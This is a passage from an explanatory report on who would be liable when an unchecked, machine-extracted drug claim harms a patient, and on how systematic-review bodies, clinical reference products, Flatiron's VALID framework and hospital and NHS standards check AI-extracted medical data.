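Suppose a prescriber sees the unchecked claim (clopidogrel, causes, stent thrombosis) and stops the drug in a patient with a new stent, who then has a heart attack. Under US law, the patient could sue several parties, though the details differ by state.

| Party | Possible basis for a claim | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriber | Care below the standard of a reasonable professional | Whether a reasonable prescriber would have opened the source |
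| Hospital | Responsibility for its staff, or carelessness in choosing and maintaining the software | How much testing a hospital has to do |
| Software developer | Negligence or a defective product | Whether the claim counts as a product or as information |
| Supplier of the knowledge graph | Negligence | Whether it owes a duty to patients, especially if it labeled the graph for research only |
| Expert reviewer | Negligence in approving the claim | Whether a reviewer owes a duty to patients of other clinicians |

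The prescriber is the most familiar target of a lawsuit, because malpractice law already covers treatment decisions. Following a computer's advice is not a complete defense. Stopping an antiplatelet drug soon after stent placement is a well-known danger, so a court could easily find that a cardiologist should have questioned an alert that recommended it. A mistake about an obscure drug interaction would be easier to excuse.

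Lawsuits against the developer are less predictable because US courts have often protected publishers of wrong information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after using a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. But courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, and the *Winter* court compared them to a compass. Courts could treat a database of extracted claims either way, because it contains information, as an encyclopedia does, but prescribing software uses it mechanically to produce a warning.

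*Hardin v. PDX* (2014), a California case, shows how a patient might overcome the publishers' defense. A woman had a severe reaction to the epilepsy drug lamotrigine after her pharmacy's software printed a shortened leaflet that omitted a serious warning. An appeals court let her case against the software company continue, partly because she argued that the software itself was defective. The ruling was preliminary and didn't decide whether the company was liable. Still, an extractor that drops a subgroup or a warning seems closer to this software than to a mushroom book.

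FDA approval can protect a manufacturer from some lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over devices that have passed FDA's most demanding review. Software that is exempt from the device rules hasn't had that review, so its developer shouldn't expect the same protection.

A new EU Product Liability Directive will cover products that enter the market after December 9, 2026, and it explicitly includes software. A patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In some cases, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove.

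The directive doesn't treat information alone as a product, however. This follows a 2021 ruling by the Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court ruled that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A plain list of extracted claims might fall outside the directive for the same reason. A claim that triggers an alert inside prescribing software probably wouldn't, because the patient could argue that the software as a whole was unsafe.

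No court in the United States or the EU appears to have decided who is liable when an unchecked, machine-extracted claim harms a patient. The older cases concern books, newspapers, charts and ordinary software, so lawyers can only argue by analogy. Contracts may also shift the cost, for example if a hospital agrees not to hold the developer responsible for errors.

In any of these lawsuits, the patient would have to show which claim the prescriber saw and how it affected the decision. That may be impossible if the database has since overwritten the claim. A verification record like the one shown earlier would help to establish what happened. It could strengthen the developer's defense if it showed that specialists had studied the trial carefully, or weaken it if it showed that a reviewer had approved the triple in four seconds.

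## What do reviewers, publishers and hospitals check in practice?

The law rarely requires anyone to read individual claims, so checking depends largely on the rules that professional bodies, publishers and companies set for themselves. Organizations that publish systematic reviews have the most detailed rules for AI that extracts data from papers.

### Systematic reviews

Guideline panels rely on systematic reviews, so one extraction error can affect the advice given to many patients. Cochrane and JBI, which work mainly on health care, share a policy on AI with two other review publishers, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Their joint position statement (Flemyng et al., 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigor or integrity. They remain accountable for the review's content,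 including any mistakes the AI makes.

Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests judgments, including AI that extracts data from a study. They generally don't have to declare AI that corrects spelling. The declaration should name the tool, its version and the date of use, and explain why the tool suits the review. It should also cover known limitations, any interest the authors have in the tool, and any steps they took to verify the output. Where practical, authors should publish their prompts and the AI's output so readers can compare the extracted numbers with the papers.

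The four organizations also support the aims of RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations by more than 30 authors. RAISE sorts the uses of AI into five categories, from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use". Cochrane has published definitions of the two that matter most for extracted claims. Under "human verification required", a person typically reads the entire output and corrects it. Under "requires validation within the review", review authors measure how well the AI performs in their own review and may use its output if the results are adequate, for example comparable to human performance.

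Thomas and Hair place data extraction in the validation category, along with screening and quality assessment, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. Review authors therefore don't always have to check everything the AI extracts. Suppose a review needs 40 items from each of 60 trials. Two people could extract the data from ten trials by hand, find that the AI did as well as they did, and accept its output for the other 50 without anyone comparing those 2,000 items with the papers. If 2 percent of them were seriously wrong, the review would contain 40 serious errors.

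In *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, Flemyng (2026) explains that anyone using a tool built on a large language model currently has to verify its output or validate it within the review. She gives several reasons to reject a tool altogether, including that its performance claims come only from the developer's own studies or that its output can't be audited.

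Published test results can overstate a tool's accuracy because the test papers may have been in the model's training data. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, compare such results to a student's 95 percent score after seeing a leaked exam. Testing the tool on the review at hand reduces the problem, especially if the papers are new.

Flemyng and Lenkewitz also give the example of a team that has to screen abstracts quickly for a review on climate change and health. If the AI performed well enough, it could make the decisions itself, provided that disagreements were flagged and people could audit every decision. Otherwise, it could only make suggestions. High measured accuracy can therefore remove the need for a person to decide on each item. The tool's own confidence scores wouldn't be enough, because they don't show how well it performs in that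 review.

In rapid reviews, one reviewer often screens the abstracts alone, with an estimated 13 percent risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. Flemyng and her co-authors suggest that AI could reduce this risk by acting as a second reviewer.

### Cochrane's thresholds for data extraction

Reviewers haven't agreed on how accurate an AI tool needs to be, so Cochrane had to choose thresholds for CESAR, a study that compares AI tools with human-only work in about 15 review updates. Each measure has two thresholds, and researchers stop using a tool if it crosses either one. Cochrane selected two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions, and says this isn't an endorsement.

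| Measure for data extraction | Stop if the estimate is | Stop if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | below 92% | below 97% |
| Major errors | above 3% | above 2% |

Sensitivity here means recall. The researchers judge a tool by the upper end of its confidence interval, which is higher for the same sensitivity when there is less data. If a tool found 190 of 200 items, its sensitivity would be 95 percent and the interval would reach 97.3 percent, so the tool could continue. If it found 380 of 400, its sensitivity would be the same, but the interval would reach only 96.7 percent and the researchers would drop it.

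The rule for major errors is harder to interpret. Flemyng explains that a tool should stop if even the most optimistic estimate misses the target. For errors, that estimate is the lower end of the interval, but her table uses the upper end for both measures. Read literally, the table would exclude a tool that made 6 major errors in 400 items (1.5 percent), because the upper end of its interval is 3.2 percent.

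*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* defines a major error as one that could lead to wrong conclusions if nobody corrected it. Losing the subgroup from the clopidogrel finding would probably be a major error. Gartlehner, who leads the study, discloses that RTI International, which he is affiliated with, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He has no personal ties to either tool.

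The 92 percent sensitivity threshold may be higher than people achieve. In the earlier comparison by Gartlehner and colleagues, people found less than 90 percent of the items they should have extracted, with or without Claude's help. If CESAR counts items the same way, both methods would fall below the threshold.

That threshold also partly reflects opinion. Flemyng (2025), in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, surveyed 92 people about how accurate reviews that use AI should be. Gartlehner presented a version of the thresholds with a minimum sensitivity of 90 percent, a level that three quarters of users expected a tool to exceed. Cochrane has since raised the minimum to 92 percent.

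Gartlehner points out in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that nobody has measured how many AI errors a review can contain before its conclusions change. The CESAR study is designed to measure this, and Cochrane expected results in the latter part of 2026.

### Reference products that answer questions with AI

Many clinicians look up treatments in an online reference while they see patients. Physicians write and edit the articles in one such reference, Wolters Kluwer's UpToDate. In late 2025 the company released UpToDate Expert AI, which it says answers questions only from those articles. OpenEvidence, which is free to US health professionals, instead searches journal papers and guidelines. Its developer has agreements with the publishers of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* to use their content.

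An UpToDate editor who writes about clopidogrel has to weigh the trials against one another and decide which patients the advice covers. When OpenEvidence answers from papers, journal reviewers have checked each paper separately, but the software selects the papers for the question and combines their findings.

In both designs, the AI's answer reaches the clinician without an editor checking it. UpToDate's AI tool could still shorten an article's advice about carriers of CYP2C19 variants into a sentence about everyone with a stent, and a clinician would have to open the article to notice. With OpenEvidence, the clinician would have to read the cited papers and consider whether the software had missed others.

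OpenEvidence announced in August 2025 that its AI had scored 100 percent on the US medical licensing exam. The company reported this score itself, and it doesn't measure how often a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it.

Independent tests have been less favorable. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), Vishwanath and colleagues tested both products on 1,000 items, half of them exam questions and half from HealthBench, a set of simulated health conversations. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all did better than both. OpenAI created HealthBench, which might give GPT-5 an advantage, and the companies have probably updated all five systems since. The result still suggests that access to good sources doesn't guarantee a good answer.

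Hurt and colleagues (2025) tested OpenEvidence on five primary care cases. Physicians found the answers clear and relevant, but the answers mostly reinforced their existing treatment plans. This finding provides little evidence about what happens when a plan or an answer is wrong.

The best evidence on citations comes from general-purpose chatbots. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that about 30 percent of the individual statements GPT-4o made with web search lacked support in the sources it cited. An AI model graded the statements, and its grades matched the consensus of physicians 88 percent of the time. Newer models and dedicated medical products may do better, but a citation alone doesn't show that anyone has checked the statement against the source.

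### Data from patient records

Flatiron Health, a US company, turns cancer patients' records into research data. Trained staff called abstractors used to read the records and fill in fields such as the date of diagnosis, but language models now do much of this work. *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework called VALID for checking the results. A cancer informatics journal published the paper in March 2026.

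VALID has three parts:

1. Expert abstractors read a sample of records, and researchers compare the model's accuracy with theirs for each variable.
2. Software looks for contradictions and implausible values in the data.
3. Researchers repeat a study with the model's data and compare the results with those from human-abstracted data or an outside source.

Researchers can also calculate accuracy separately for different demographic groups, which could reveal that a model does worse on some patients' records.

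In *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?*, Flatiron oncologist Cohen (2025) explains why accuracy on each variable isn't enough. If a date is wrong by a few days, a treatment can appear to start before the diagnosis. A model can also be accurate for cancer drugs overall but poor for the one drug a study examines. Cohen says Flatiron no longer releases a new machine-extracted dataset without applying VALID.

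Flatiron researchers have tested the framework on prostate cancer in two countries. In *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer (PC) Real-World*, Ward, Qian and colleagues examined data on 373,524 US patients. Two abstractors read each record in test sets of 349 to 500 patients. The model's F1 score was 2.1 percent lower than the abstractors' for the first diagnosis and its date, and 0.5 percent lower for whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment. Ward and colleagues report these gaps but not the scores, so readers can't tell how accurate the abstractors were.

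The two datasets also produced similar study results. Median survival was 25.3 months in the model's data and 24.4 months in the data extracted by people, for patients whose first treatment for advanced, hormone-resistant disease was a common type of hormone-blocking drug. An earlier lung cancer study, *Replication of Real-World Evidence in Oncology Using Electronic Health Record Data*, reached similar conclusions from machine-extracted and expert-abstracted data.

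Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, in *Extending the Validation of Accuracy for Large Language Model (LLM)-/Machine Learning (ML)-Extracted*, did the same with 13,901 UK patients and had the records of 587 abstracted twice. The model came within 2.6 percentage points of the abstractors on diagnosis dates when a difference of 30 days was allowed. As a plausibility check, the researchers looked at how many patients had surgery to remove the prostate, which is unusual once the cancer has spread. The data showed this surgery for 0.3 percent of patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis and 15.2 percent of those whose cancer had come back.

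Lhoste and colleagues also compared the model's data with the national cancer registry. One-year survival for stage IV disease was 85.4 percent in the model's data and 84.3 percent in the registry, and the share of patients whose cancer had spread at diagnosis was 18.6 percent and 16.4 percent, respectively. This comparison could expose mistakes that the model and Flatiron's abstractors both make, but some of the difference could arise because Flatiron's clinics treat a different mix of patients.

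VALID is good evidence that a dataset is suitable for a particular kind of study, but much weaker evidence about any one patient. If the model dated 100 diagnoses a month too early and another 100 a month too late, median survival would barely change, but 200 records would be wrong. In the US study, each test set contained at most about one patient for every 750 in the dataset. Before using the same data to choose a patient's treatment, a hospital would need someone to check that patient's record.

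*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* describes a workflow in which people verify what a language model extracts from records. The workflow was faster and more accurate than fully manual review, and the researchers still consider human verification essential. Flatiron's own studies are encouraging, but a test by researchers outside the company would be more convincing.

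### Hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies. The voluntary guidance advises hospitals to set up a group to oversee AI, ask vendors how they tested their tools, assess risk and bias, and monitor performance after installation. It also advises them to monitor a tool more closely when it has more influence on patient care, and to report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them.

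This guidance concerns tools as a whole. A hospital could follow it by testing a chatbot on local cases and tracking complaints, without asking whether anyone had checked the claims in the chatbot's knowledge graph.

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two compulsory safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organization that installs the software. Both organizations must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with suitable experience and knowledge of risk management. Each also keeps a hazard log and writes a safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The clinical safety officer has to approve this work, however high the software's accuracy score is.

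For a clopidogrel alert, the hazard log might include "alert tells prescriber to stop a drug the patient needs". The manufacturer could control this hazard by having a cardiologist check every claim about stopping antiplatelet drugs. It could also rely on prescribers to read the source, which is a much weaker control. The standards require someone to consider the hazard, but they don't require experts to read each claim.

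In January 2024 guidance on large AI models, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends that governments require independent audits after release when a model is used on a large scale, and that the auditors publish their findings. WHO also warns that health workers may overlook errors because of automation bias. Its recommendations aren't binding, and an audit could cover only a tiny fraction of the answers a general-purpose model can give.

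Many hospitals don't test their AI locally. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analyzed 2023 survey data from 2,425 hospitals. About 65 percent used predictive models, such as software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Of the hospitals that used them, 61 percent had tested a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had tested for bias. A federal survey for 2024 found higher rates.

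These surveys cover predictions, which hospitals can test more easily than extracted claims. If software predicts that a patient will deteriorate within two days, the hospital can check after two days whether that happened. A wrong claim in a database about a rare drug interaction is harder to catch, because the hospital may not see a patient on both drugs for years.

### Approved tools with unchecked claims

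The table shows who does the checking under each set of rules or type of product, and whether a score can replace a person.

| Setting | Who checks | What they check | How much they check | Can a score replace a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews under RAISE | Review authors | Extracted data against the papers | All the output, or enough to validate the tool in that review | Yes, for individual items, if authors measured the tool's accuracy in their review |
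| AI answers from expert-edited text | Editors, then the clinician | Editors check the articles; the clinician can check the answer | Every article, but no answer before the clinician sees it | No editor approves each answer |
| AI answers from papers | Journal reviewers, then the clinician | Reviewers check each paper; the clinician can check the answer | Each paper before publication, but no answer before the clinician sees it | No editor approves each answer |
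| Research data under VALID | Abstractors and researchers | Accuracy, contradictions and study results | A sample of records, plus checks on the dataset | Yes, for records outside the sample |
| US hospitals under the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | The hospital's AI oversight group | The tool's performance, risks and bias | Depends on the risk | No fixed rule |
| NHS hospitals and suppliers | Clinical safety officers | Hazards and ways to control them | Every hazard they identify | Not for approving the safety case |
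| WHO guidance | Independent auditors | Models after release | Models in large-scale use | No fixed rule |

A hospital can approve a tool without reading most of its claims. Suppose it tests a chatbot on 200 clinical questions, and the chatbot retrieves five claims for each answer from a graph of 30,000. The test would involve at most 1,000 claims, about 3 percent of the graph. Even these might not be properly checked, because the chatbot could answer correctly despite retrieving a wrong claim.

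The approval also covers only the version the hospital tested. If the supplier adds 500 claims one month later, the chatbot can use them immediately. A hospital could require the supplier to report such changes and have experts check any new claims about doses, contraindications or stopping a drug before the chatbot uses them.

Claims can also go unchecked because each party relies on another to check them. A hospital may assume that the supplier checked the claims, while the supplier expects clinicians to open the sources. A clinician may take the hospital's approval to mean that someone has already checked them. The contract could prevent this by stating who checks each type of claim and requiring the supplier to provide the verification record. For the clopidogrel alert, the hospital's pharmacists could then see whether a cardiologist had read the trial or the supplier had only tested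 the software as a whole.
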